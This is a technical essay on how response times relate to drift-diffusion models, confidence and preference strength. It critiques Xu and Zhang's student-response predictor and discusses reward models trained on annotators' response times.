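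Questions that are hard for a student may not be hard for the network. A student may slow down at 83 − 47 because it requires borrowing, while the network, which gets nearly everything right, may process it like any other subtraction. Xu and Zhang compared the network's features with two simpler inputs, the encoded characters and the raw digits. The time-error axis on their chart runs only from 0.35 to 0.39, so the choice of input changed the error by a few percentage points at most.

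With the network's features, the classifier's accuracy was 0.961 and its F1 score was 0.900. Accuracy is the share of questions on which it predicted the student's actual answer, whether or not that answer was right. F1 combines the share of the student's "true" answers that the classifier predicted with the share of its "true" predictions that matched the student's answer.

Only about 19.5% of the questions in Xu and Zhang's test set for the arithmetic network were divisible, so the right answer to most of them was "false". If students rarely made mistakes, a program that always predicted "false" would score about 80%, which makes the network's 96.1% accuracy less impressive.

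The test set did not consist of the questions that the students saw, but the classifier's own scores imply the same share. An accuracy of 0.961 leaves 3.9% of questions on which student and classifier differ. If F1 refers to "true" answers, as seems likely, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2A}{2A + 0.039} = 0.900$$

where A is the share of questions on which both chose "true". This gives A = 0.176. Adding half of the 3.9% gives 19.5%, the average of the share of "true" answers among the students and among the predictions. F1 is the more informative score here, because a program that always predicted "false" would get zero.

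A pocket calculator is a stronger baseline. It would always predict the right answer, so it would match the students' answers whenever they were right. If the students' accuracy was 96%, the calculator would do as well as the classifier without using any student data. The arithmetic network is almost a calculator, and its features contain nearly everything the classifier needs to work out the right answer. The 0.961 may therefore mean only that both the system and careful, paid university students can do the sums.

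The classifier would be useful if it predicted which questions a student gets wrong. Overall accuracy hardly measures this because errors are rare. A better test would count how many of the student's errors the classifier predicted and how many it predicted that didn't happen.

The inputs don't identify the student either, so a classifier trained on everyone's data makes the same prediction for any student who sees the same question at the same point in the session. To make personal predictions, Xu and Zhang have to train a separate model on one student's data, which they also did for response times.

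### How the progress bar changes the predicted time

The regressor's predicted time is R_t, and the classifier's probability for the answer it predicts is R_p, the predictor probability. Xu and Zhang use these two numbers to draw an evidence path. It starts at 0.5, where both answers are equally likely, and reaches a boundary at R_p after R_t seconds. (The December 2023 text once gives the boundary as R_t, which must be a misprint because R_t is a time. The 2025 description of the system has R_p.)

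The path is a sigmoid, a smooth curve that only rises. Xu and Zhang justify it by writing that people solving maths questions "are usually more confident given more time to answer", whereas social decisions could be more random. The predictions don't depend on whether people really deliberate this steadily, because the path is fixed in advance and arrives exactly at the time the regressor predicts.

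The simulation agent then changes the arrival time. It is a reinforcement-learning model that acts five times a second, once per frame. In each frame it receives the encoded question and an image of the progress bar, and it outputs an action between −1 and +1. A positive action pushes the evidence towards the boundary, a negative one holds it back, and zero leaves it alone. The size of the push is

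$$\text{push} = \text{action} \times \lambda \times \frac{R_p - 0.5}{f R_t}$$

Here f is 5 frames per second, so fR_t is the number of frames the path would take on its own. The fraction is the average distance the path covers per frame. Xu and Zhang call λ a discounting factor. It keeps the agent's pushes small compared with the path's own movement.

Suppose R_t is 4 seconds and R_p is 0.95. For simplicity, assume a straight path and an illustrative λ of 0.2. The path has to climb 0.45 in 20 frames, which is 0.0225 per frame. If the agent outputs +1 in every frame, it adds another 0.0045 per frame, for a total of 0.027. The evidence has climbed 0.432 after 16 frames and 0.459 after 17, so it crosses the boundary at frame 17, and the predicted response time falls from 4 seconds to 3.4.

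Under these assumptions, the agent can shorten the response time by at most about a sixth, with an action of +1 throughout, and lengthen it by at most a quarter, with −1 throughout. Predicted times come in steps of 0.2 seconds, and a trial ends after 50 frames, or 10 seconds.

The agent gets its reward when the trial ends. If its prediction is closer to the student's real response time than the regressor's was, the reward is the share of the regressor's error that it removed:

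$$r = \frac{E_{\text{regressor}} - E_{\text{agent}}}{E_{\text{regressor}}}$$

where each E is an error as a share of the real time. If the student in the example took 3.2 seconds, the regressor's error was 25% and the agent's is 6.25%, so the reward is 0.75. If the agent does no better than the regressor, it gets zero. There is also a penalty of 1 for running past the 50-frame limit, but as printed it applies only when the agent's prediction is the better one.

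This reward is flawed because it doesn't penalize the agent for making a prediction worse. If the regressor is off by 25% on each of two trials, an agent that reduces one error to 10% and raises the other to 50% earns 0.6 and 0, an average of 0.3. It would earn nothing by leaving both predictions alone, even though its changes raise the average error from 25% to 30%. In practice the agent did reduce the average error, but a reward that also subtracted points for worse predictions would match that aim better.

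### How much the simulation agent improves the prediction

The regressor alone had a mean absolute percentage error of 0.365 in the December 2023 version. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports 0.302 for the complete system with the simulation agent, using a general model trained on all the students. For an answer that takes 4 seconds, this reduces the average error from about 1.5 seconds to about 1.2.

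The two figures may not be strictly comparable. The 2025 paper describes the data as 25,000 trials rather than 21,157, so the training and test sets may have differed. In the December 2023 paper's direct comparisons, the agent also improved on the regressor.

Xu and Zhang trained the system in four ways: on everyone's data, on one group's, on one student's, and on data from all but one student in a group. Leaving one student out tests the system on a new user. This method also keeps the answers in order, so it can show whether the predictions follow a student's changes in speed during a session.

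They also built another agent without the evidence path. It takes in all five seconds of the progress bar at once and outputs a single correction to the regressor's time. Both agents did better than the regressor, and the agent with the path had lower errors and higher correlations with real response times in most comparisons. It also trained in 4.4 minutes, compared with 38.3 minutes for the other agent on the same hardware.

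Xu and Zhang credit these advantages to the drift-diffusion model, but the two agents differ in other ways. The rival receives a description of the bar made of 51,200 numbers from a large image network, while the other agent receives one picture at a time. The rival can also change the time by up to 10 seconds in either direction, which gives it many more bad predictions to explore. A fairer comparison would give the rival the same small pictures and the same limited range, and have it multiply the regressor's time by a number.

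It is also unclear how much of the improvement has to do with time pressure. The regressor has no information about the bar, so a first step would be to give it that information, which would make it a better baseline. The regressor and the agent also learn from different measures of error. Support vector regression essentially minimises errors in seconds, while the agent's reward depends on percentage errors. Using percentage errors favours low predictions, because overestimating a short time can produce a very large percentage error.

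For example, suppose students take 2, 4 or 8 seconds equally often on some type of question. A prediction of 4 seconds has an average percentage error of 50%. An agent that has learned nothing about the bar can reduce the error to 47.5% by outputting +1 in every frame, which lowers the prediction to 3.4 seconds.

The group without a bar provides some evidence of this kind of correction. For each trial, the agent produces a running total of its pushes, which Xu and Zhang call a time pressure effect trajectory. They describe the trajectories as divergent for students who never saw a bar, even though these should be flat because the students were under no time pressure. The agent must be correcting something else in these trials, such as the regressor's errors on particular questions.

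Xu and Zhang instead conclude from the trajectories that random pressure regulates students best, because the agent's actions varied least and its pushes were largest on average in the random group. This evidence is weaker than it seems. They trained the agent to match response times, which had fallen most in the random group, so the agent had to push hardest there.

The comparison with each student's own average matters most here, because the general model has no input that distinguishes fast students from slow ones. A simple personal average could plausibly have an error below 30%.

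*CogReact* extends the evaluation beyond arithmetic and the progress bar. Its abstract refers to "diverse environmental influences across various cognitive tasks", and Xu and Zhang's conference slides for the paper list new tasks and new kinds of feedback under generalisation. Neither source names these tasks or kinds of feedback, or gives numerical results. The extension matters because the design needs a network that can do the task. Such a network is easy to get for remainders, where a program can generate and mark every possible question, but harder for judgements with no agreed answer. The figures of 0.961, 0.365 and 0.302 are all for arithmetic, so they don't show how well the system does on other tasks.

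### The predictor probability cancels out

Suppose the classifier gives the answer a probability of 0.70 instead of the 0.95 used in the worked example, with everything else the same. The path now has to climb 0.20 instead of 0.45. It rises 0.01 per frame, plus 0.002 from the agent. It has climbed 0.192 after 16 frames and 0.204 after 17, when it crosses the boundary. The predicted response time is again 3.4 seconds.

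This is no coincidence. Let D stand for R_p − 0.5, the distance from the starting point to the boundary, and let N stand for fR_t, the number of frames the path takes on its own. After n frames the path alone is at 0.5 + D g(n/N), where g is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The agent's pushes add λD/N times the sum of its actions so far. The student answers in the first frame for which

$$0.5 + D\,g\!\left(\frac{n}{N}\right) + \frac{\lambda D}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \;\ge\; 0.5 + D$$

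where a_i is the action in frame i. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides and dividing by D leaves

$$g\!\left(\frac{n}{N}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \;\ge\; 1$$

R_p cancels out because a higher probability moves the boundary farther away but also makes the path steeper and the pushes larger in the same proportion. The agent can't reintroduce R_p, which is not among its inputs. It does see the question, so it may learn to act differently on questions that happen to have a high R_p, but it would do the same if the boundary were at any other height.

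This result is inferred from the December 2023 equations, and Xu and Zhang did not report it with them. It also depends on how they draw the sigmoid, which they describe only as running from the starting point to the boundary. If they stretch the same curve to fit each question, g is always the same and the cancellation is exact.

Xu and Zhang might instead use the standard logistic curve, which equals 0.5 at zero, and cut it off where it reaches R_p, so that its shape depends on R_p. At 0.70 the path is nearly straight, and the example still takes 17 frames. At 0.95 the path rises quickly and then flattens out, so a steady push saves more time near the end and the answer comes after 14 frames, or 2.8 seconds. R_p would then affect the prediction, but only through the curve's shape, and nobody has fitted that curve to data on how certainty changes people's response to a progress bar. Xu and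 Zhang have published their code, so readers can check whether R_p matters by running one trial with both values and the same actions, then comparing the times.

If the cancellation holds in the code, the evidence in the model doesn't affect the predicted time. With a straight path, the predicted time is the regressor's time divided by (1 + λ × the agent's average action), rounded up to the next frame. This may still be a reasonable way to forecast response times, because it lets the correction change as the bar fills up. But it would work just as well without the boundary or the classifier.

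### What a diffusion model would add

The system borrows the idea of evidence reaching a boundary from the drift-diffusion model but leaves out most of what makes that model informative. For example, its evidence path has no noise, so the same question, at the same point in the session and with the same bar, always produces the same response time, apart from any randomness in the agent's actions. A drift-diffusion model predicts a whole distribution of response times, including the long tail of slow responses.

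The evidence path can also reach only one boundary, because the classifier determines the answer before the path begins. With an R_p of 0.70, the student should give the other answer about 30% of the time, but the system always predicts the likelier one. It therefore can't explain why errors happen or predict whether they are slower than right answers.

Finally, Xu and Zhang's system takes the response time as an input, predicted by a regressor. In a diffusion model, drift and boundary together determine both the answer and the time, so the two predictions constrain each other. Suppose the boundary and noise are both 1, and one question has a 95% chance of a particular answer and another has 70%. The drifts must then be about 1.47 and 0.42, and the mean decision time is 54% longer for the second question. Xu and Zhang's regressor can predict the same time for both questions, or a shorter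 time for the second, and the system will still fit a path to the prediction.

The classifier and regressor produce roughly the quantities that a proper model would need. If R_p were the real probability that a student gives an answer and R_t the real mean decision time, the formulas for accuracy and time would determine the drift and boundary. The table below gives the resulting values for a time of 4 seconds and noise of 1. The last two columns show what happens if the progress bar then raises the drift by 20%.

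| R_p | Drift | Boundary | Mean time with the bar | Probability of the answer with the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.58 | 2.56 | 3.5 s | 0.97 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 2.06 | 3.9 s | 0.73 |

The probability no longer cancels. The same increase in drift saves half a second on the first question but only a tenth of a second on the second, where noise contributes more to moving the evidence to a boundary.

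The bar could also work by making students less careful. On the first question, lowering the boundary by 10% instead of raising the drift gives the same mean time of 3.5 seconds, but the probability of the answer falls to 0.93 rather than rising to 0.97. This difference matters when deciding whether to show the bar, but Xu and Zhang's system can't be used to detect it because its pushes change only the time.

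Besides new equations, a real diffusion model would need R_p to match how often a particular student gives that answer, whereas R_p now measures the machine's certainty about students in general. The regressor's time also includes the non-decision time. The task, a subtraction followed by a division with up to 10 seconds to answer, is the kind of reasoning that Ratcliff and McKoon say the drift-diffusion model does not cover. The model might therefore fit these students badly, but its predictions about their errors and slowest answers could be tested against the 21,157 responses.

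## What response time reveals about confidence and strength of preference

The probability that Xu and Zhang's classifier assigns to an answer differs from the student's own certainty, but the two are easy to confuse, especially because Xu and Zhang draw the probability as the height that the student's evidence reaches. A tutoring program that offers help to hesitant students would need the student's certainty. Asking students how certain they are interrupts their work, so designers would like to infer it from response time, which is easy to record.

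### A fast, sure and wrong answer

Suppose a student has to judge whether 71 ≡ 37 (mod 4). The difference is 34, which is not divisible by 4, so the right answer is "false". But this student always forgets to reduce the tens after borrowing. He gets 44, which is divisible by 4, so he clicks "true" after two seconds. He would say he was 95% sure. A classifier trained on his past answers, which include many such slips, gives "true" a probability of 0.9.

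The predictor probability is then 0.9 and his confidence is 0.95, while his accuracy on such questions is perhaps 0.1. A program that treated either of the first two numbers as accuracy would not help him, although he needs help more than most. Judging his accuracy by his speed would lead to the same mistake, because in the drift-diffusion model his evidence moves quickly and reliably to the wrong boundary.

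Strength of preference matters when a choice has no right answer, such as between tea and coffee. It is how much more someone likes one option than the other. This differs from confidence, since she may be certain that she likes tea very slightly more. Someone choosing between two flats may expect to like one much more, but have little confidence in that because she has seen only photographs.

Confidence is also a poor guide to which people are more accurate. *Response Time as a Proxy for Decision Confidence* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) cites an earlier meta-analysis of perceptual tasks that found a correlation of only 0.13 between people's average accuracy and their average confidence. Average confidence therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variance in average accuracy between people.

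### Confidence when the difficulty is unknown

In the basic drift-diffusion model, slow answers are as likely to be right as fast ones if every question is equally hard. Yet people usually feel less sure of an answer that took them a long time.

The model can explain this if people don't know in advance how hard a question is. Easy questions tend to produce quick answers, so a long decision is a sign of a hard question, and people get hard questions wrong more often.

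Suppose the drift varies from question to question, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The correct answer is "yes" when the drift is positive and "no" when it is negative, and questions with a drift near zero are hard. The person knows this distribution but not the drift of the question in front of her. Her evidence reaches the "yes" boundary, +a, after a decision time of t.

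By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible drift is now proportional to how common that drift is, multiplied by how likely it was to produce her evidence path. A path that ends at height a after time t is more likely under drift v than under no drift by a factor of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{va}{s^2}-\frac{v^2t}{2s^2}\right)$$

The twists and turns along the way don't matter. Multiplying this factor by the original bell curve gives another bell curve, with

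$$\text{mean}=\frac{a}{t+s^2/\sigma^2},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{s^2}{t+s^2/\sigma^2}$$

"Yes" is right if the drift is positive. The probability of that depends on how many standard deviations the mean lies above zero:

$$P(\text{right}\mid t)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{s\sqrt{t+s^2/\sigma^2}}\right)$$

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. With all the constants set to 1, the probability of being right is 0.79 for a decision that takes 0.5 seconds, 0.72 at 2 seconds and 0.66 at 5 seconds.

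All three cases end with the same evidence, but evidence that took 5 seconds to build up came in at a lower average rate, so noise is more likely to have produced it. Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch (2024), in *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models*, describe a version in which every drift is equally likely beforehand. The term s²/σ² then disappears, and confidence depends on the evidence divided by the square root of the time. The three probabilities become 0.92, 0.76 and 0.67.

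In the first version, taking ten times as long lowers the probability by only 13 percentage points, and differences between people can easily outweigh that. For example, a careful person with a boundary of 2 who takes 2 seconds has a 0.88 chance of being right, while a hasty person with a boundary of 1 who takes half a second has a 0.79 chance. The slower person should be more confident here, so it makes sense to compare a response time with the same person's other times rather than with someone else's.

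The formula also defines being right narrowly, as the drift pointing towards the answer given. For the student who forgets to reduce the tens, the drift does point towards "true". The formula may describe how sure he should feel given the evidence in his head, but it can't show that the evidence is bad.

### Whether slowness itself lowers confidence

People might feel less sure on slow trials because they take decision time into account, as an ideal reasoner would, or simply because those trials are harder. Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*.

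In their first experiment, six people watched moving dots and judged whether the motion was up or down. They answered by looking at one of two bars, and where along the bar they looked showed how confident they were. A single eye movement therefore gave both the answer and the rating, with no time in between to reconsider. At any given strength of motion, slower answers came with lower confidence, even on trials that repeated exactly the same sequence of dots. People were also more confident in their fast errors than in their slow ones.

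The second experiment slowed people down without making the motion weaker. On half the trials with the faintest motion, the display played the preceding frames backwards for 160 milliseconds, roughly cancelling the evidence they had provided. None of the five participants reported noticing anything odd. The reversal added about 223 milliseconds to the average response time but had no detectable effect on accuracy, although the pooled sample was large enough to detect a change of 4.5 percentage points. Confidence still fell, by about the amount predicted from the relationship between response time and confidence on people's other trials.

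We would expect this from the derivation. The viewer doesn't know that the motion is just as strong on trials with a reversal, so the extra time gives her good reason to suspect a hard trial. The sample was small, though, with only five people. Accuracy may also have dropped slightly, because the reversal couldn't cancel the noise in their brains, but Kiani and colleagues found that in four of the five, confidence fell by more than the small change in accuracy would explain.

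Kiani and colleagues also found that among answers with the same response time, people were more confident when the motion was stronger. The formula can't explain this because, with a single evidence path, the evidence is always at the boundary a when the person answers, so only the time can vary. They therefore use two running totals, one for each direction, and let confidence depend partly on how far behind the losing total is.

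Another possibility is that people keep weighing the evidence after they answer. *Gender and anxiety reveal distinct computational sources of underconfidence* uses a model in which confidence depends on all the evidence gathered by the time of the rating. Doubts that arise after the answer are sometimes strong enough to change a person's mind, but they come too late to affect the response time.

Hellmann and colleagues tested whether time directly affects confidence, using data from four existing experiments with 16, 42, 20 and 6 people. In their model, confidence depends on the evidence divided by the total accumulation time raised to a power λ, so time has no direct effect if λ is zero. They compared this model with one that fixes λ at zero, using Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another. The Bayes factors in favour of a direct effect were above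 900 in two experiments, 3.7 in a third and 2.0 in the last, which they count as inconclusive.

The strength of this evidence depends on the rest of the model. Hellmann and colleagues include a second process that tracks how visible the stimulus is, regardless of which answer it supports. Without it, only two of the four experiments favoured a direct effect of time, each by a factor of about 4.6.

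People could also show the same pattern without tracking time. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* considers a boundary that changes during the decision. If the boundary falls, later answers rest on less evidence, so confidence based on the evidence alone would also fall.

For a program that infers confidence from response time, the strength of the correlation matters more than its cause. In the four experiments of *The relationship between confidence and gaze-at-nothing oculomotor dynamics during decision-making*, the average correlation between decision time and reported confidence ranged from −0.10 to −0.32. The strongest of these accounts for only about 10% of the variation in confidence. Kiani and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to more complex, slower decisions, which would include modular arithmetic.

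### How well response time separates right answers from wrong ones

A tutor may care more about whether a student's answer is right than about what the student feels. Miyoshi and colleagues measured how much response time and confidence each contribute to predicting whether an answer is correct, using 16 perceptual datasets with 536 people in total. Each task had two possible answers and constant difficulty within each condition.

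The study used meta-d′, which measures how well a signal separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones. It is zero if the signal carries no information. Meta-d′ has the same units as d′, the standard measure of how well a person does the task. Participants' d′ averaged 1.23.

| Signal | Average meta-d′ |
|---|---|
| Response time | 0.63 |
| Confidence rating | 0.95 |
| Both combined | 1.08 |

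On average, response time carried about two-thirds as much information as a confidence rating, and combining the two improved on the rating alone by about 15%. Results varied considerably between datasets, and the rating was significantly better than response time in only six of them.

The basic drift-diffusion model predicts a score of zero for response time when difficulty is constant and there is no bias. The score of 0.63 is therefore further evidence that drift varies between trials that look equally hard. Some people had negative scores, meaning their faster answers were wrong more often than their slower ones. Miyoshi and colleagues reproduce such scores in simulations by varying the starting point, which is how Ratcliff and Rouder explained fast errors. A program that treats speed as a sign of accuracy would be wrong about these people most of the time.

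Low-confidence answers were another exception, with accuracy highest at middling speeds and lower for the very fastest. Miyoshi and colleagues suggest that people sometimes answer too soon and realise it immediately. A program that measured only response time would mistake these premature answers for confident ones.

All these tasks were perceptual, and the experimenters controlled their difficulty. In ordinary use, questions vary in difficulty, which should make response time more informative, but they also vary in length and wording. RTNet could predict people's confidence for each picture partly because it processed the pictures. Similarly, a program that uses both the question and the response time should do better than one that uses only response time.

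### From choices and times to strength of preference

The drift-diffusion model applies to preferences if the drift stands for how much more a person likes one option than the other. Write each choice as +1 for tea and −1 for coffee. The mean choice then equals 2P − 1, where P is the probability that she chooses tea, so the earlier formula for v/a becomes

$$\frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean decision time}}=\frac{v}{a}$$

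If she chooses tea 88% of the time, her mean choice is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. If her mean decision time is also 0.76 seconds, the ratio is 1.0.

The ratio is especially useful for preferences because it is hard to tell from choices alone how strong a strong preference is. Someone who likes tea a lot and someone who likes it enormously will both choose it nearly every time. The table shows this for a boundary and noise of 1. The last column gives the number of choices without response times needed to estimate the drift as precisely as one choice with its time, assuming the model is exactly right and the boundary is known.

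| Drift (strength of preference) | Share choosing the preferred option | Mean decision time | Untimed choices worth one timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 s | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 s | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 s | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 s | 34 |

Response times add a great deal of information when preferences are strong, but almost none when preferences are weak, because the choices themselves then vary enough to be informative.

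The ratio gives the drift rate divided by the boundary (v/a), not the drift rate itself. It can still rank one person's options if her caution stays constant, because a is then the same for all of them. Comparing people is a problem because a can differ between them. If two people like tea equally but one has twice the boundary, the more careful one will appear to like it half as much.

The calculation also needs decision times, but a computer records response times, which include reading and clicking. If an analyst fails to remove 0.4 seconds for these, the mean time in the example becomes 1.16 seconds and the ratio drops from 1.0 to 0.66. The estimate shrinks proportionally more for stronger preferences because their true decision times are shorter. With the boundary at 1, a drift of 3 is estimated as 1.36 and a drift of 0.5 as 0.35, so a preference that is six times as strong as another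 appears to be only about four times as strong.

A constant delay at least leaves the ranking intact, but one that varies with the question can change it. If one pair of options has long descriptions, people will take longer to read them, and the analyst may mistake the extra reading time for a weak preference.

### How people interpret each other's hesitation

People make this kind of inference in everyday life. A friend who takes several seconds to accept an invitation probably isn't very keen. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) compared such judgements with a drift-diffusion model run in reverse, which estimates the strength of a preference from the choice and its response time.

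In the first experiment, 415 people watched videos of someone taking 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds to choose between items in two bowls. They then rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item, on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strongest preference). Each extra second lowered the rating by 2.87 points on average, from about 36 at 3 seconds to about 19 at 9 seconds. About one viewer in ten ignored the time and always gave the highest rating.

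A second experiment, with 478 people, tested whether viewers could use response times to predict a choice when earlier choices didn't settle it. The person in the video chose A over B after 3 seconds and A over C after 9. These choices don't show whether the person prefers B or C. But the slower decision suggests that C came closer to A, and viewers expected the person to choose C over B. Their predictions averaged 8 points towards C on a scale from 0 (no idea) to 50 (very likely). When the person chose B over A quickly and C over A slowly, viewers leaned towards B by 14.5 points. Predictions were stronger, at 22 to 25 points, when the choices alone showed which option the person preferred.

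Gates and colleagues then told viewers that the person was feeling either meticulous or careless. A careful person has a high boundary and rarely reaches it quickly without a strong preference, so a fast choice should be stronger evidence of preference when the person is careful. Gates and colleagues report that viewers used this information as the model predicts.

The researchers set how long the people in the videos took to choose, so the experiments show how viewers interpret hesitation but not how often those interpretations are right. Viewers in the experiments could allow for a person's caution when they were told about it, but a program would have to estimate it.

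### Training reward models on response times

Developers train language models and image generators partly on human preferences. People compare two outputs and choose the better one, and a reward model learns from these choices to score new outputs. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a choice probability. The drift-diffusion formula for accuracy has the same form, so adding response times is a natural extension.

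*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* uses both choices and response times to learn preferences in a program that chooses its own questions, such as an online shop trying to find a customer's favorite product. Customers skip most products, so their choices are nearly all the same, but they may skip a hopeless product faster than one that almost tempted them. The method calculates the ratio of mean choice to mean decision time for each question, then fits a linear regression that predicts this ratio from the features of the options. In simulations based on three real-world datasets, it picked the wrong product less often than a method that used choices alone. Each method had a fixed amount of the customer's time rather than a fixed number of questions, which is realistic because slow answers use up the customer's patience.

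That method needs several answers to the same question to calculate the averages. Training data for reward models often contains only one answer per pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, deal with this by first training one model to predict the mean decision time, t, for each pair, and another to make a rough estimate of the preference, r₀. They then look for the preference r that minimises the average of

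$$\big(Y-(T-t)\,r_0-r\,t\big)^2$$

where Y is the choice, coded +1 or −1, and T is the actual decision time. If r₀ is equal to r, the predicted time t cancels out and leaves Y − rT, which averages zero when r is correct. A small mistake in the predicted time therefore does little damage. Without the middle term, any such mistake would feed straight into the estimated preference.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear reward models, the error of the choice-only method can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows only polynomially. The last column of the table above shows the same effect for a single question. Their method also had lower error than training on choices alone when tested on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 generated images. However, they simulated the choices and response times with a drift-diffusion process, using an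 existing reward model in place of human taste, so the test shows how useful response times would be if people behaved exactly like the drift-diffusion model.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption, using only the order of response times instead of a formula for them. It groups comparisons that should be alike, such as all those by one annotator, and ranks the comparisons within each group from fastest to slowest. The reward model then learns to score the chosen option above the rejected one, with larger gaps for faster choices. If an annotator took 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 over another, the two pairs would be in the same order even if the second had taken 23 seconds.

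On artificial data in which each group had its own overall speed, ResponseRank did as well as the standard method with 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the response times removed this advantage, so it came from the times. But the times were simulated, and when Kaufmann and colleagues applied the method to language models, they used agreement between annotators instead of response time as the sign of a strong preference.

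Annotators also differ in what they prefer, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies reward models that adapt to a new person from examples in the prompt. It proves that choices alone are not enough to do this for every possible person, and that adding response times removes this limitation. The proof assumes that several independent annotators have identical preferences and the same boundary. If their boundaries differed, a cautious annotator would look like one with weak preferences. ResponseRank's groups are meant to avoid this confusion.

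These results make a good theoretical case for recording response times, but a test on annotators reading real text could turn out very differently. Comparing two long answers from a language model can take minutes, most of them spent reading. Sawarni and colleagues note that non-decision time may depend on the text, and they show that their method is not very sensitive to small errors in estimating that time. Their result does not cover an error of a minute when the decision itself takes a few seconds.

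### What one slow answer can mean

When a student takes nine seconds over a question that usually takes four, the delay could have several causes. Each affects a different part of the model or lies outside it, and each requires different evidence to identify.

| Cause | Part of the model | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard question or weak preference | Low drift | Other answers to similar questions are slow, and more of them are wrong or inconsistent |
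| Caution | High boundary | The person is slow on most questions but accurate |
| Slow reading | Long non-decision time | Time rises with the length of the text, even on very easy questions |
| Distraction | None | Occasional very long times, unrelated to the question |
| Poor connection | None | The time measured on the user's device is shorter than the time measured at the server |

Network delay is the easiest source of error in response times to remove. It doesn't affect the measurement if the user's device records both when the question appears and when the user clicks.

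Distraction is harder to handle because a few long delays can dominate an average. For the person with a mean decision time of 0.76 seconds and a preference ratio of 1.0, phone messages that delay one answer in twenty by ten seconds would raise the mean by half a second and lower the ratio to 0.60. Removing very long times helps, but the cut-off can also remove genuine slow decisions, which are the most important ones to keep when a program is used to detect hesitation.

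Lapses of attention can also make answers faster. Bian and colleagues model people as switching between an engaged state, in which they weigh the evidence, and a lapsed state, in which they guess. In the lapsed state, the drift is zero and the starting point is midway between the boundaries, so both answers are equally likely. The state on one trial affects the probability of each state on the next, so the researchers can use a run of answers to judge whether someone has stopped paying attention.

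They applied this to a task in which people judged whether a cartoon face had a short or a long mouth, over 200 trials. Patients with depression were engaged less often than healthy people, and responded more slowly when they were engaged. An average over all their trials would mix the two effects. A quick guess would look like a strong preference in a preference task and like confidence in a quiz.

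Even without any of these complications, one response time contains very little information about the drift. With the boundary and noise at 1, the mean decision times for drifts of 1 and 0.5 are only 0.16 seconds apart, while individual times have standard deviations of about 0.58 and 0.74 seconds. It would take about 135 answers of each kind before the difference between their average times reached twice its standard error. If the answers were marked right or wrong, the difference in accuracy would reach that threshold with about 54 of each. Where a program can mark the answers, it should use the marks as well as the times.

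Repeated measurement makes it possible to estimate drift, boundary and non-decision time separately, and to learn what is normal for one user. But repeating a question exactly can backfire because people remember their answers, so similar questions are safer for arithmetic. For preferences, repetition can be useful in itself. *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making* measures how certain people are about their ratings both by asking them directly and by checking how consistently they rate the same items.

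Confidence ratings capture information that response times cannot, such as doubts that arise after the answer. But people use rating scales differently, and two of the six participants in Kiani and colleagues' first experiment used only a small part of the scale. A rating of 70% from one person may mean the same as 90% from another, so ratings, like response times, are best compared within one person.

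A program could ask for a confidence rating on perhaps one question in ten and use the ratings to learn how response time relates to confidence for that user. It could then estimate confidence from response time on the other questions, or stop trying if the relation was weak. The program would still have to mark the answers to find the student who forgets to reduce the tens, because he is both quick and sure and so wouldn't stand out by his response times or ratings.

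## Does deliberation move steadily towards an answer?

The steadily rising path that Xu and Zhang use looks nothing like the ragged ones of a drift-diffusion model, so it needs a justification. Theirs has three steps:

1. Social decisions can be random, but solving a maths problem "could be relatively monotonous".
2. People solving maths problems are usually more confident if they have more time.
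3. A sigmoid can therefore stand for the path from the start of a question to the answer.

They also needed a complete path for each question, because the simulation agent acts frame by frame. Fitting a standard drift-diffusion model produces only a distribution of response times. They add that the sigmoid worked well in their simulations.

"More time" in the second step is ambiguous, because a teacher can make a student think for longer or the student can choose to. Confidence can also rise on average over many questions without rising steadily during any of them. The second step could therefore mean that average accuracy improves when people have to think for longer, that the evidence never falls during a decision, or that people are surer of slow answers than of quick ones. In a drift-diffusion model, only the first of these is generally true.

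### Having to wait and choosing to wait

Suppose a person has to keep weighing the evidence until a beep sounds, and then gives whichever answer is ahead. After t seconds the evidence has a mean of vt and a standard deviation of s√t, so the probability of a right answer is

$$P(\text{right at time } t)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{v\sqrt{t}}{s}\right)$$

With a drift of 0.5 and noise of 1, the probability that the accumulated evidence favours the option the drift points towards is 0.69 after one second and 0.84 after four. A person who knows this should be more confident after four seconds, as Xu and Zhang say.

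The improvement stops if people make up their minds before the beep. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* points out that when the experimenter controls how long a display lasts, the decision is probably complete on most trials well before the display ends. If the person in the example stops weighing evidence once her total reaches a boundary of 1, her accuracy can't exceed 73%, however long she has to wait.

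When people choose their own time, the relation usually reverses, and slower answers are less accurate. In a model with the boundary and noise set to 1, an easy question with a drift of 2 takes 0.48 seconds on average and is answered correctly 98% of the time. A hard question with a drift of 0.5 takes 0.92 seconds on average and is answered correctly 73% of the time. If both are equally common, the easy question accounts for 68% of the answers given at 0.25 seconds but only 7% of those given at two seconds. The table compares accuracy on this mixture under the two arrangements.

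| Time | Right answers when a beep sets the time | Right answers when the person sets the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 72% | 90% |
| 1 s | 83% | 82% |
| 2 s | 88% | 75% |

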